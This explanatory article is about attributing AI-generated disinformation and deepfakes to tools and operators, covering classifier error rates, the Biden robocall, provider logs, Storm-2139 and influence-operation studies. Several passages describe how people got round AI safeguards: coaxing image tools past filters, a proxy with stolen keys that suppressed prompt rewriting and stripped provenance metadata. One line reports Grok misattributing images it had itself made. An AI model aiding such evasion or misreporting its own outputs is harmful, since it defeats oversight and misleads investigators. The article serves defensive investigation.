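Forging a fingerprint should be harder than removing one, because the altered picture has to resemble the output of a particular model, not just stop resembling that of its real source. A misleading fingerprint can also arise by accident. If somebody generates a picture with one model and retouches it with another, the picture may carry traces of both, and a classifier may identify only the retouching tool. Giusti and colleagues assembled 5,000 real portraits in which editing models had changed part of the face, in some cases twice with different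 models. They expected small edits to leave weaker traces, making the editing tool harder to identify.

### How often a match is right

A classifier's accuracy is not the probability that a particular match is correct. Suppose one tool makes 10% of the images an investigator receives, and the classifier attributes to it 90% of its images and 5% of all others. A third of the matches to that tool would then be wrong. The 5% is at the low end of the error rate OpenAI reported for its DALL·E 3 classifier, which, as Thieu and colleagues note, flagged about 5–10% of images from other AI models.

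The tool made 100 of 1,000 images. The classifier correctly attributes 90 of those 100 to the tool, but it also wrongly attributes 45 of the other 900 to it. Therefore, 90 of its 135 matches (67%) are correct.

Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 images come from models the classifier has never seen, and that it wrongly names the tool for 20% of those. The matches then consist of:

- 90 images that the tool did make
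- 30 of the 600 images from other sources the classifier knows
- 60 of the 300 images from unseen models

Only 90 of these 180 matches (50%) are correct, even though the classifier recognises the tool exactly as well as before.

Whether 20% is realistic depends on how the errors are distributed among the known generators. In Infantino and colleagues' test, the 52% of images that were not rejected would be about 5% for each of the ten known generators if the errors were spread evenly. They probably aren't, because a new model that shares components or training data with a known one is likely to resemble it more than the others. Most of the errors may be images wrongly attributed to the tool that an investigator suspects.

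As with watermark detectors, a match is more convincing when there is already reason to suspect the tool. If the tool made half of the images and the classifier's training data covered all the sources, 95% of matches would be correct at the same error rates.

### Operation Overload and Flux

Investigators have used this kind of classifier on Operation Overload, a pro-Russian disinformation campaign that impersonates real people and organisations. *Operation Overload*, which the Finnish software company CheckFirst worked on with the London-based nonprofit Reset Tech, counted more than 700 emails and nearly 600 pieces of false content from September 2024 onwards. The researchers said the operators had made most of this content with the help of AI tools, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a reprint of a WIRED article.

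The researchers ran some of the images through SightEngine, a commercial classifier, which gave a 99% likelihood that they came from Flux, a family of image models from the German company Black Forest Labs. The researchers found it hard to identify the other tools.

The 99% score probably overstates the certainty. Such a score normally measures how well an image fits one generator compared with the others in the classifier's training data, so an image from a model outside that data can also score high. Getting the same result for several images adds less certainty than it seems to, because if one unknown model made all of them, the classifier could make the same mistake each time.

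An independent test gives some reason to think that Flux is easy to recognise. Of the ten generators Giusti and colleagues tested, their classifier was best at separating the two versions of Flux from the rest, and both still ranked highest after three changes to the image. The test used a different classifier and only faces, so it supports the Flux finding without confirming it.

Even if the finding is correct, it does little to identify who made the images, because many people with no connection to Russia use Flux. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*, by ISD (a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation), tied posts to the campaign through other evidence, such as account creation dates, stolen logos, QR codes, AI voiceovers and contact with suspected bot networks. That attribution would still hold if the images came from another model.

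### Text and voice

A short post may have only 50 words to measure, while even a small picture has hundreds of thousands of pixels. Anyone can also reword the post or ask a second model to do so. Identifying the model behind a short text from its style alone should therefore be much less reliable than identifying the one behind a picture.

Voice recordings contain more evidence. A typical cloning system first works out how the words should sound and then uses a component called a vocoder to turn this into audio. Pindrop, a company that sells protection against voice fraud, claims that both stages leave traces, and that its software can also detect whether the user typed the words or spoke them. It compares recordings with more than 350 systems. But a match with a voice system doesn't necessarily identify the product. While investigating a fake recording of Kamala Harris, Pindrop found that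 one website offering an imitation of Harris's voice seemed to run on a system called TorToise, which other sites could also use.

Even an AI company can fail to identify the tool used to make a video with a synthetic presenter. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation called Stop News, whose operators used OpenAI's models to turn long Russian texts into video scripts and translate them into French. Some of the videos featured an AI-generated newsreader. OpenAI said the newsreader did not appear to come from its own models, but it could not confirm which service had made the clips.

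### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Caller ID showed a number belonging to the family of a former state Democratic Party chair who had nothing to do with the call. Investigators had two largely separate lines of evidence, the sound of the voice and the route of the calls.

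Balasubramaniyan (2024) published the audio analysis four days later in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*. Pindrop's software removed silence and noise from the 39-second recording and cut it into 155 quarter-second segments. A neural network summarised the audio as a "fakeprint", which the company compared with 122 text-to-speech (TTS) systems. Pindrop reported a 99% likelihood that the voice came from the start-up ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components".

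ElevenLabs had a public classifier for recognising its own output. Murphy, Metz and Bergen report in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (2024) that Bloomberg journalists ran a copy of the call from the attorney general's office through it. The classifier gave a likelihood of only 2% that ElevenLabs had made the voice, but 84% for a copy that Pindrop had cleaned. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support channel had indicated that the classifier worked only on the original audio file, which neither Bloomberg nor Pindrop had. The 2% was therefore almost worthless as evidence that another tool had made the voice. Balasubramaniyan cites the 84% as confirmation of Pindrop's result but does not mention the 2%.

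Other detectors that Bloomberg tried flagged the voice as fake but could not identify the tool. PolitiFact ran the call through four detectors, and an expert it consulted advised against relying on any of them.

Stronger evidence may have come from ElevenLabs. After learning of Pindrop's findings, the company traced the recording to a user and suspended the account, according to an anonymous source whom Murphy and colleagues quote. If this is right, ElevenLabs did something no outside classifier can do. The company declined to comment. State investigators still could not confirm on February 6 that the voice came from ElevenLabs, according to the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024).

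By then they had already traced the calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a decision by the US telecommunications regulator, describes the route:

1. An industry group that traces illegal calls found that Lingo Telecom was the first phone company to carry a number of them.
2. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation.
3. Life Corporation said that a company under the same ownership, Voice Broadcasting, had used its equipment to make the calls.
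4. Voice Broadcasting had made them for a client, the political consultant Steve Kramer.

In February, the Attorney General's Office named Life Corporation and one individual as the source of the calls, and said it was still investigating whether the company had acted for someone else. Readers who took "source" to mean the person behind the scheme would have blamed the wrong people.

Emails and payment records showed the remaining steps. Kramer sent a script to an acquaintance, who made the recording and returned two versions the same day. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. Kramer then sent Voice Broadcasting the recording and a list of voters, and chose the false caller number. The company made 9,581 calls. In an interview with investigators, Kramer admitted to writing the script and choosing the number. The FCC imposed a civil penalty of $6 million in September 2024.

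The FCC's order also states that the acquaintance used ElevenLabs. It cites an NBC News report based on the acquaintance's own account, and Pindrop's analysis, which it says concluded that ElevenLabs' system generated the message. The order omits Pindrop's qualification about similar components. The acquaintance's account still makes the conclusion credible, but someone who read only the order would overestimate how definite the audio analysis was.

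## Reconstructing prompts and methods, from public threads and provider logs

After identifying the tool, an investigator usually still has to find out how someone used it. Engineers need this information to fix the tool's safeguards, and in Britain it can help prove that a suspect created or requested an illegal image. The image itself seldom reveals the method, so the best evidence is a record made when the user created it. Users post some of these records publicly, and the company that runs the tool may have much better ones in its logs.

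### Evidence that users leave in public

People on forums often post the prompts they used, or claim to have used. In the 4chan thread that Graphika linked to the Taylor Swift images, for example, users asked each other for prompts. A prompt posted next to a picture is good evidence of the general method, but the user may have left out a step, such as uploading a photograph or retouching the result. An investigator with access to the tool can try the prompt, replacing any real person with an invented one. If the prompt works, the investigator learns only that it can produce that kind of picture. A failed attempt is even weaker evidence, because the company may have tightened its safeguards since the original picture was made.

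Some image files contain more reliable evidence. Several programs for running image models at home save the prompt in the file, along with the name of the model, any LoRAs and the seed, a number that determines the random noise from which the picture starts. Anyone can edit this text, but an investigator who has the same model and LoRAs can test it by generating the picture again with the saved settings. If the result is almost identical to the original, the settings are very probably genuine, because a forger would have had to find a different combination that gives the same picture. The test is rarely possible with a copy from social media, because many platforms remove this text from uploads.

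Users' own claims about their tools are weaker evidence, because some people boast and others don't know what they are using. López G. carefully reports such statements as claims, writing that 4chan users "claimed" their LoRAs could produce sexual images of Olympic athletes and that one user "alleged" having made such a file. Sellers also have a reason to mislead. In February 2026, Google reported that some underground AI services presented themselves as independent models but relied on commercial ones whose safeguards had failed. A customer who repeated the seller's claim would unknowingly name the wrong tool.

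A chatbot's answer about which tool made an image is no more reliable. In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, another Graphika report, Patane describes X users who replied to pictures of naked or lightly dressed women by asking Grok which app had made them. Grok named specific undressing services, although it had made some of the pictures itself.

Outsiders can occasionally read the actual prompts. Patane found 54 publicly viewable chats on an AI platform in which somebody asked for articles promoting an undressing service and several other sexual AI sites. The prompts were similar or nearly identical, and 44 of the chats linked to the same profile page. Timestamps in the pages' source code show that several chats were created within about ten minutes. Patane inferred that the same person or group was behind them, but could not tell whether whoever created the chats meant them to be public.

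### Estimating a prompt from a picture

When no record exists, software can estimate a prompt from the picture, which researchers call prompt inversion. *EDITOR* (2025) defines the goal as finding the prompt p* for which the generator's output M(p*) is as close as possible to the picture x. Its method has three stages:

1. A captioning program describes the picture in words, and a text encoder turns this description into a list of numbers, the form in which the generator receives its instructions.
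2. The software generates a picture from these numbers, measures how far it differs from x and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times.
3. It converts the final numbers back into words.

The measure of difference is the mean squared error. If three points have a brightness of 10, 20 and 30 in the target and 12, 20 and 27 in the new picture, the error is (4 + 0 + 9) / 3, or about 4.3.

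This method needs access to the generator's inner workings. *PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues, 2026) needs only the pictures the generator produces. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate prompts and keeps the most successful ones. *PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) doesn't use the generator at all, and assembles a prompt from descriptions of the scene that software can check against the picture.

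None of these methods can reliably recover the user's actual words, because a user can describe the same hospital scene in hundreds of ways, and a generator may produce much the same image from many of them. The random starting noise makes the search harder still. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a prompt alone cannot reliably reproduce a picture closely, and therefore estimates the noise as well. Suppose that, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pictures from the true prompt score between 0.70 and 0.85, depending on the noise, and pictures from a wrong prompt score between 0.68 and 0.83. With one picture from each, the software could easily score the wrong prompt higher.

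Inversion also produces prompts for pictures that nobody made with a prompt. Mallick and colleagues designed their method for original copyrighted works as well as AI-generated images, so a plausible prompt is not evidence that AI made the picture. For the fake picture of Mitch McConnell, inversion would presumably describe an old man in a hospital bed, whether the user had typed such a description or had uploaded a photograph and asked for changes.

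Inversion is least useful for images made by getting round a safeguard, which are the cases that interest engineers most. In 2024, OpenAI told The New York Times that its safeguards included refusing requests that name a public figure or ask for explicit content. People who get round such a safeguard often do so by not describing the picture plainly. Inversion produces a plain description, which may be the request that the tool would have refused. An investigator can use it to search forums or logs for similar wording, but shouldn't quote it as the user's prompt.

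### From coaxing mainstream tools to running local models

Graphika's work on 4chan shows how the evidence has changed. In the challenges that produced the Swift images, users tried to bypass the safeguards of mainstream tools. By the 2026 Winter Olympics, they were also sharing LoRAs for models that run on a user's own computer. López G. attributes this change to wider access to AI tools and stricter moderation of the mainstream ones. The more skilled users still answer some requests with older methods, such as face-swapping and undressing tools.

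Open Measures found a similar development on 4chan's Technology board, where users circulated dozens of guides to generating images. Most combined links to AI tools with LoRAs and instructions for running models offline. The guides rarely mentioned sexual images of real people, but people who replied often indicated that they wanted to make such images. A researcher who classified the threads by the guides alone would have missed this intent.

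Open Measures also counted posts with at least one of 41 terms for AI image-making and, among those, posts that also contained a sexual term. The two counts often rose together. This is weak evidence that interest in sexual images drove the growth, because the second group is part of the first and would tend to grow with it anyway.

The main methods leave different evidence:

| Method | What may be public | Who may have logs |
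|---|---|---|
| Coaxing a mainstream tool past its safeguards | Shared prompts, complaints about refusals, a provenance mark on the image | The company that runs the tool |
| Using an undressing app or website | Advertisements, the service's logo | The app's operator, and any company whose model it uses |
| Swapping a face into an existing picture | The two source pictures | The operator, if the program runs online |
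| Running a local model with a LoRA | The LoRA, settings saved in the image file | No AI company |

Someone who runs a model locally has no account with a provider, so investigators have no provider records of payments, internet addresses or refused requests. The prompts and failed attempts may exist only on the user's computer, and the user can delete them. The best remaining lead may be the LoRA itself. On 4chan, users shared a link to a folder with LoRAs of three Olympic athletes and a news anchor from Missouri. The file-sharing site may have a record of the account or internet address that uploaded the folder. The choice of victims could also help, since far fewer people would think of targeting the news anchor than an Olympic champion. But the person who uploaded the folder may only have collected files that others trained.

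### How a provider connects content to an account

A company that runs a model can start from a harmful post and search its logs for the source, or start from a suspicious account and look for its output elsewhere on the internet. Either way, the investigation involves the following steps:

1. Match the content. Investigators can search stored text for the exact wording, and compare pictures by perceptual hash or by an identifier in the watermark.
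2. Compare the times. If the tool produced the text before anybody posted it, the log entry may be the source. If the entry is later, the user may have pasted in a public post to translate it or write a reply.
3. Examine the account, including its phone number, payment details and internet addresses.
4. Look for other accounts with the same details or behaviour.
5. Read the prompts, including those before and after the one that produced the content.

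The links between accounts vary in strength. Two accounts that pay with the same card probably belong to the same person or organisation, unless somebody stole the card. A shared internet address is weaker evidence, because thousands of people can use the same one through a university or a VPN (a service that hides a user's own address). Matching behaviour is most convincing when it is unusual. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. A program requested the material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts. A new account requesting the same batches would be easy to recognise.

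Conversations can reveal more about users than technical data does. The users of three accounts run for Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles to Claude. People can lie to a chatbot, so Anthropic also relied on the branding in the users' documents and public information about them.

Matches between model output and published text also vary in strength as evidence. Anthropic found a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that was identical to text from Claude. It also found headlines on another Russian site, RIA Novosti, that differed slightly from Claude's. The identical post is strong evidence, but the similar headlines are much weaker because two writers summarising the same event may choose nearly the same words.

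### The Storm-2139 case

A log identifies the customer, who may not be the person who typed the prompt. Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that gave people unauthorised access to image generators. Microsoft sued its members in December 2024, and the details below come mainly from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which contains only Microsoft's allegations.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited images with its Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses. An API key is a secret string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to prove it has access. The keys had been stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. According to the complaint, Microsoft did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys. SecurityWeek,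 summarising Microsoft's account, reports that the group used credentials exposed in public sources, though this may apply to only some of them.

The system worked as follows:

1. A user typed a prompt into a program that the group distributed.
2. The program sent the prompt to an intermediary server, which forwarded it to Microsoft as a request with a stolen key.
3. Microsoft's service generated the image.
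4. The intermediary server recorded the prompt, saved a copy of the image on a computer in Virginia and sent a response to the user.

Microsoft's records would therefore link the image to the company whose key the group had stolen. The intermediary's logs could connect prompts to the group's users, so they would be valuable evidence for anyone who could obtain them.

The complaint also shows how limited a provider's records can be. The Azure service stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and stores nothing if Microsoft has allowed the customer to switch off abuse monitoring. Microsoft employees may read stored material only if the monitoring system has flagged it and a manager approves. An image discovered two months after it was made may no longer have a log entry.

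Even a surviving log may contain two versions of the prompt. By default, the service rewrites a user's prompt to make it safer before generating the image, and returns the revised prompt with it. The group's program tried to prevent this rewriting and notified users when the service rejected a prompt. According to Microsoft, these features helped the group find ways around the filters. An investigator who quotes a logged prompt should therefore say whether the user typed it or the service rewrote it.

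Microsoft attached signed credentials to the images, identifying its service as the source. The group's system could replace this metadata with its own, so an investigator who trusted the metadata in a later copy could have attributed the image to the wrong tool.

The amended complaint names four people, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft accuses all four of providing tools or infrastructure and links them to code repositories, web domains or stolen credentials. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating any criminal proceedings, but did not rule out suing later. Four users who allegedly made abusive content, including sexual images of celebrities, appear only under aliases. Three more allegedly used stolen access without making anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

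Microsoft had therefore publicly identified some of the people who ran the system, but not those who made the images. Developers may be easier to trace because they publish code and register domains, whereas users could stay hidden behind the intermediary. Naming the developers still served some of Microsoft's aims, which *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) lists as stopping the defendants, dismantling their operation and deterring others.

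### Attributions in the latest threat reports

Most evidence from providers' logs reaches the public through threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have detected. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to write social media comments promoting a supposed research institute in Israel. Readers saw mostly English comments, but OpenAI could see from its logs that the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they had done so.

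OpenAI also reported that its models did not generate the articles on the institute's website, and that 34 of the 36 it checked were copied from elsewhere. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on October 8, 2026. One case concerned a Russian operation in Latin America that ran a fake research organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content with it. These internal reports are good evidence of what the operators told their superior but weaker evidence of what they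 achieved, because people who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate.

The fake organisation also employed local researchers. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI as saying the evidence suggests these researchers "had no idea" they were working for a Russian operation. An investigator who identified only the researchers would have blamed the wrong people.

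Anthropic encountered a similar problem with a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. According to the platform's dashboard, its fake accounts drew millions of views or other reactions for a single politician. Anthropic says it cannot verify these figures.

The companies word their attributions in several ways, and the claims differ in both precision and certainty:

| Report and case | Wording | What it claims |
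|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026, fake institute | Accounts "very likely originated in Russia" | A country |
| OpenAI, June 2025, comment spam | "apparently from the Philippines" | A country |
| Anthropic, September 2026, Russian media | "high confidence" that users passed output to state media | Ties to organisations |
| Same report, Iranian propaganda | Users "working within or on behalf of" state institutions | Ties to an organisation, possibly a sponsor |
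| Same report, fake news in Bangladesh | One person, with no proof that the party was involved | An individual's location, but no sponsor |
| Same report, hacking of Ukrainian targets | "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard" | A possible match with a known Russian group |

The last attribution relies partly on other people's reporting. The phrase "consistent with" is also weak, because the same evidence could be consistent with another group. The case is still headed "Russian espionage", with no qualification.

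The title of OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, makes a stronger claim than its text, which describes two groups of accounts "likely originating from China". The title drops "likely", and readers may take "PRC-linked" to mean that the Chinese government was involved, when the phrase in the text refers only to a country.

Google can draw on a wider range of evidence. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* combines information from Google's Gemini models with the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's business that investigates break-ins for clients. Google can therefore sometimes compare a model's logs with traces on a victim's computers. The November edition covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini. Google's public descriptions can still be general. CyberInsider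 reports that Google attributed one large credential theft, which took less than six hours to build and launch, to a "financially motivated" actor, a description that gives a motive but does not identify the culprit.

### The dispute over evidence that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can check some of what these reports contain. Anyone can compare the institute's copied articles with the originals. Maier (2026) notes in *AI in the Crosshairs* that Anthropic supplies concrete technical indicators for each case, which other companies can look for on their own systems. But only the provider can confirm that a particular account produced a particular post. Maier therefore cautions that threat intelligence a company generates about itself is limited in what it can teach anyone.

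Anthropic attributed a 2025 hacking campaign to a Chinese state-linked group. The Express Tribune described the attribution as "still under scrutiny". Although Anthropic has seen the logs, its 2026 report refers cautiously to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" that the company documented in November 2025.

The companies also have an interest in publishing threat reports, which can make them look vigilant and their models look powerful. WDBO pointed out that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it released its September report. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one of the two campaigns was connected to accounts that claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI called this entirely false and may well be right, but it was investigating an accusation against itself.

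None of this shows that the attributions are wrong. The choice of cases may be a bigger problem for anyone compiling statistics. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity rather than typical misuse, so counts of the countries or methods in its report would poorly represent misuse in general.

Providers have privacy and security reasons for withholding evidence. Microsoft did not name the celebrities in the Storm-2139 images, to protect their privacy. It also left the images and prompts out of its court filings to prevent "further circulation of harmful content", according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. Publishing a prompt that defeats a filter may help other people defeat it too, and publishing details of a company's detection methods can help them avoid detection. Logs may also contain private information about people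 who did nothing wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic say they share information on such cases with authorities, and Anthropic also shares it with industry partners.

These are good reasons not to publish the logs, but they don't rule out independent checks. An outside examiner bound to secrecy could confirm that a log entry exists, that it is older than the post and that the two texts match. A company could also say which evidence links an account to a culprit without publishing the conversations, as Anthropic did in the Iranian cases. A lawsuit can test the evidence more strictly, but mainly if the defendants appear and contest it, which people in other countries may not do.

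### Where provider logs run out

Each company sees only the part of an operation that uses its own service. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and that some users switch between AI models. In October 2025, it reported that a likely Russian operation had used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. The fake-news producer in Bangladesh generated at least 1,500 image prompts with Claude, which could not make images. Anthropic therefore has only the prompts, and another company may have the pictures without knowing they were meant to illustrate fake stories.

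When someone misuses a stolen account or API key, suspicion can fall on its owner. Anthropic found that hackers had used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a case from Google's research described by SecurityBrief US, an intruder entered a company's cloud account, switched on AI services there and requested more computing power. The provider's records would list that company as the account holder. Investigators therefore need to check whether the address, timing and type of request fit the customer's normal use before they treat the customer as a suspect.

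## Combining the evidence, and how often attributions are wrong

By this stage, an investigator may have an early forum post, a watermark result, a classifier's score and a statement from the company that runs the tool. Some of these findings will be much more informative than others, and several may go back to a single source. One way to reach a verdict is as follows:

1. Write down one claim, such as "members of this forum made the image", and list the rival explanations. The list should include copying from elsewhere, a deliberate attempt to mislead and the possibility that nobody has thought of the right answer yet.
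2. For each finding, estimate how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if a rival explanation were true.
3. Group the findings that come from the same source, and count each group once.
4. Combine the groups into a probability for this claim, then start again with the next claim.

A finding that fits every explanation about equally well should hardly change the conclusion, even if it looks suspicious. The free security certificates of fondfbr.ru are an example.

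### Independent and repeated findings

Suppose an image came from one of four forums, and an investigator considers them equally likely. Forum A then has a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. The investigator finds an archived thread in which a Forum A user asks for exactly this kind of picture. The investigator judges that such a request is four times as likely if the image came from Forum A as if it came from another forum. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 3, or a probability of about 57%.

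A newspaper then reports that the image came from Forum A. The investigator thinks such a report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by three gives 12 to 3, or a probability of 80%.

This last step assumes that the reporter had separate evidence. If the reporter only read the same thread, the article adds no evidence and the probability stays at 57%. The investigator has to find out what the article is based on before giving it any weight.

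The ratios are estimates, and the result is sensitive to them. Halving both, to 2 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, would lower the final probability from 80% to 50%. Repeating the calculation with more cautious ratios shows whether the conclusion still holds.

In real cases, sources often overlap only partly. Lim's *Case study* describes an investigation by Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, into an operation it called Endless Mayfly. It began with a fake article on indepnedent.co, an imitation of the British news site The Independent. Over 22 months, the researchers collected 135 such articles and found that their content served Iran's interests. Eight of the ten websites that most often cited the articles shared an IP address or registration details.

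The researchers then compared their findings with those of the security company FireEye, Facebook and Twitter, which had all linked parts of the same network to Iran. These three attributions were not fully independent, because Facebook had acted on a tip from FireEye. But FireEye had found phone numbers and registration details that Citizen Lab lacked. Facebook presumably checked its own account records, so its conclusion deserves some weight, though less than if it had found the accounts on its own.

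Citizen Lab concluded with moderate confidence that the operation was "Iran-aligned". The researchers could not rule out a sympathiser or someone trying to make Iran look guilty. Either would also publish articles that served Iran's interests, so collecting more articles would not have helped to exclude them.

### A chain of claims

The investigator may also want to tell the whole story of the image, which requires several claims to be true together. Suppose the probabilities are:

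- 0.9 that the post in Forum A was the image's first appearance anywhere
- 0.8 that somebody made the image there, if the first claim is true
- 0.6 that the maker used a particular tool, if both of the other claims are true

The probability of the whole story is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.43. The story is therefore more likely to be false than true, even though each claim in it is probably true. Readers may not notice this, because added details tend to make a story more convincing even though each added claim can only lower its probability.

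The 43% figure is the probability that all the claims are right together, not that the claim about the tool is right. If the image had a watermark from the tool's maker, the claim about the tool could be 95% likely whether or not Forum A was involved. Reporting only the combined figure would hide this, so the investigator should give a separate verdict on each claim.

### The Stolen Faces study

A study from McGill University in Montreal is a good model of partial attribution. Steel (2026), in *Stolen Faces*, describes a network of 257 TikTok and 36 Instagram accounts that posted 3,201 videos between August 7 and November 4, 2026. The operators took footage of real influencers, added AI-generated voices and redrew the lips to match. Most of the videos were about Canada, and those about its trade war with the United States drew 71% of the views. The study reaches a different degree of certainty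 on each claim:

| Claim | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts belong together | Same format, titles, captions and typos | A network of at least 293 accounts |
| The videos alter real footage | Hair and eyes match the originals, but mouths do not | Stated as fact |
| The operators are outside North America | Times of posting and registration | "Almost certainly" |
| The operators are in a particular country | Chinese-language settings or a registration in China on some accounts | A lead only |
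| The network serves a particular purpose | No visible way to make money, and no consistent side in the trade war | Unknown |

Shared typos are good evidence that accounts belong together. Two people who comment on the same news may well choose similar titles, but they are unlikely to make the same spelling mistakes. Someone could have copied the captions from another account, mistakes included, but that is a much better explanation for one or two stray accounts than for a network of nearly 300.

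The evidence of manipulation is even stronger. In June 2026, the American influencer Ashley Hetherington posted a video about dating as a Christian woman. In October, an Instagram account called Raven posted a video in which Hetherington seemed to discuss Canadian job losses and Alberta's referendum. The researchers lined up the two videos and measured how closely their pixels matched in different areas, on a scale where 1 means identical. The typical score was 0.90 for the hair and 0.84 for the eyes, but only 0.61 for the mouth.

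The hair and eyes would not have moved in step with the first video if Hetherington had recorded a second one, and probably would not have if software had generated the whole face from scratch. The comparison therefore excludes the main alternatives to altered footage. It also showed that Hetherington did not make the statements, but it cannot identify the product that altered the video.

The judgement about location depends mainly on timing. The network's activity dropped off during the night in East and Southeast Asia. In summer, midnight to 7 a.m. in Beijing is noon to 7 p.m. in Toronto, when operators in eastern Canada and their audience would normally be awake. Software can schedule posts for any hour, but the times when the operators registered their accounts did not fit North America either.

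Hours of activity can exclude a continent more easily than they can identify a country, since Western Australia and parts of Siberia share Beijing's time zone. The Chinese settings and registrations narrow this down somewhat, but they may belong to a supplier. Graphika's *PuppetMaster* describes a Chinese influence operation that used Facebook accounts from a seller. Graphika concluded with high confidence that the seller was in Bangladesh. An investigator who had only the seller's traces might have attributed the operation to the wrong country. Steel therefore has good reason to treat China only as a lead.

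News coverage lost some of this care. *Network of deepfake videos spreading 'politically divisive' falsehoods in Canada* (The Canadian Press, CityNews, 2026) opens by calling the network "likely based outside of Canada", which is less certain and less specific than the study's conclusion, though the article gives the correct wording further down. Four days later, Serapio (2026), in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*, wrote that the network was possibly in "east or south Asia". The study had referred to Southeast Asia. South Asia normally means India and its neighbours, and the study offers no evidence for that region.

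### Politics or money

The network's purpose is harder to establish because the findings fit several explanations. According to CityNews, the researchers suggested that the operators might be building audiences for later use, testing a tool or service, or working for someone who wanted to influence Canadians. The lack of advertising income makes an ordinary money-making scheme less likely, but it is consistent with all three suggestions. The videos also took both sides in the trade war, which makes it less likely that a client wanted one side to win, though a client could still have wanted Canadians to quarrel.

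Some of the same researchers had encountered this problem in April 2026. *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 YouTube channels that encouraged Alberta to leave Canada. The presenters claimed to be Albertans but made mistakes that no local would make, such as calling the Alberta Prosperity Project the "Atlanta" Prosperity Project.

There is good evidence that the channels worked together, though one part of it could easily be counted twice. Ross and colleagues found the channels by looking for titles nearly identical to those of a channel they already knew, and they later list near-identical titles as a sign of coordination. Any group of channels they selected this way would have shown that sign. The channels also shared more than 25,000 segments of news clips, which is much better evidence because it was not a criterion for selecting them.

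Ross and colleagues called the evidence about origin and intent inconclusive. They still flagged the channels as a potential covert influence operation, because the channels did not identify any real person or organisation behind them and had no ties to Alberta's secession movement. They also thought political influence was a plausible aim, partly because the channels spoke favourably of joining the United States in about 7% of one-minute segments mentioning Alberta, compared with 0.6% on genuine separatist channels. This difference is good evidence that the channels were not run by ordinary separatists, but much weaker evidence of a political motive, because someone who earns money from YouTube views also has a reason to exaggerate. Ross and colleagues mention easy engagement as a possible motive.

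CBC News, part of Canada's public broadcaster, then looked for the people behind the channels. One of its reporters told BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in western New York, that at least three channels were connected to the Netherlands. The main evidence was a digital trail linking three people there to accounts that had hired actors for the videos. DutchNews' *Dutch trio behind wave of fake Canadian propaganda videos* (2026) reports that one of the three admitted involvement and the other two denied it. It also links the trio to an online course on making money from anonymous YouTube channels.

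Money is now the more likely motive for the channels that CBC traced. This doesn't show who ran the others, and someone who normally makes videos for advertising income could also take on a political client. But anyone who had publicly blamed a foreign government in April would probably have been wrong about at least some of the channels.

Before CBC News traced the videos to Dutch YouTubers, Pixel Envy's blog post *The Online Spam Campaign to Support Alberta Separatism* noted that X's public location labels for two of the most-viewed channels pointed to the Netherlands. The blogger thought this was probably the effect of a VPN. After CBC published its findings, Pixel Envy's *Dutch YouTubers Behind Alberta Separatist Videos, Finds CBC News* conceded that it was not a VPN.

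The guess was reasonable, but it did not justify ignoring the Dutch label. Suppose the blogger had started with a 5% probability that the operator was in the Netherlands, or odds of 1 to 19. Operators in the Netherlands would show a Dutch label perhaps 70% of the time, while operators elsewhere, who could choose a VPN connection in any of dozens of countries, might show one 10% of the time. The label is therefore 7 times as likely if the operator is in the Netherlands, which raises the probability from 5% to 27%. That is still less likely than not, but high enough to be worth investigating.

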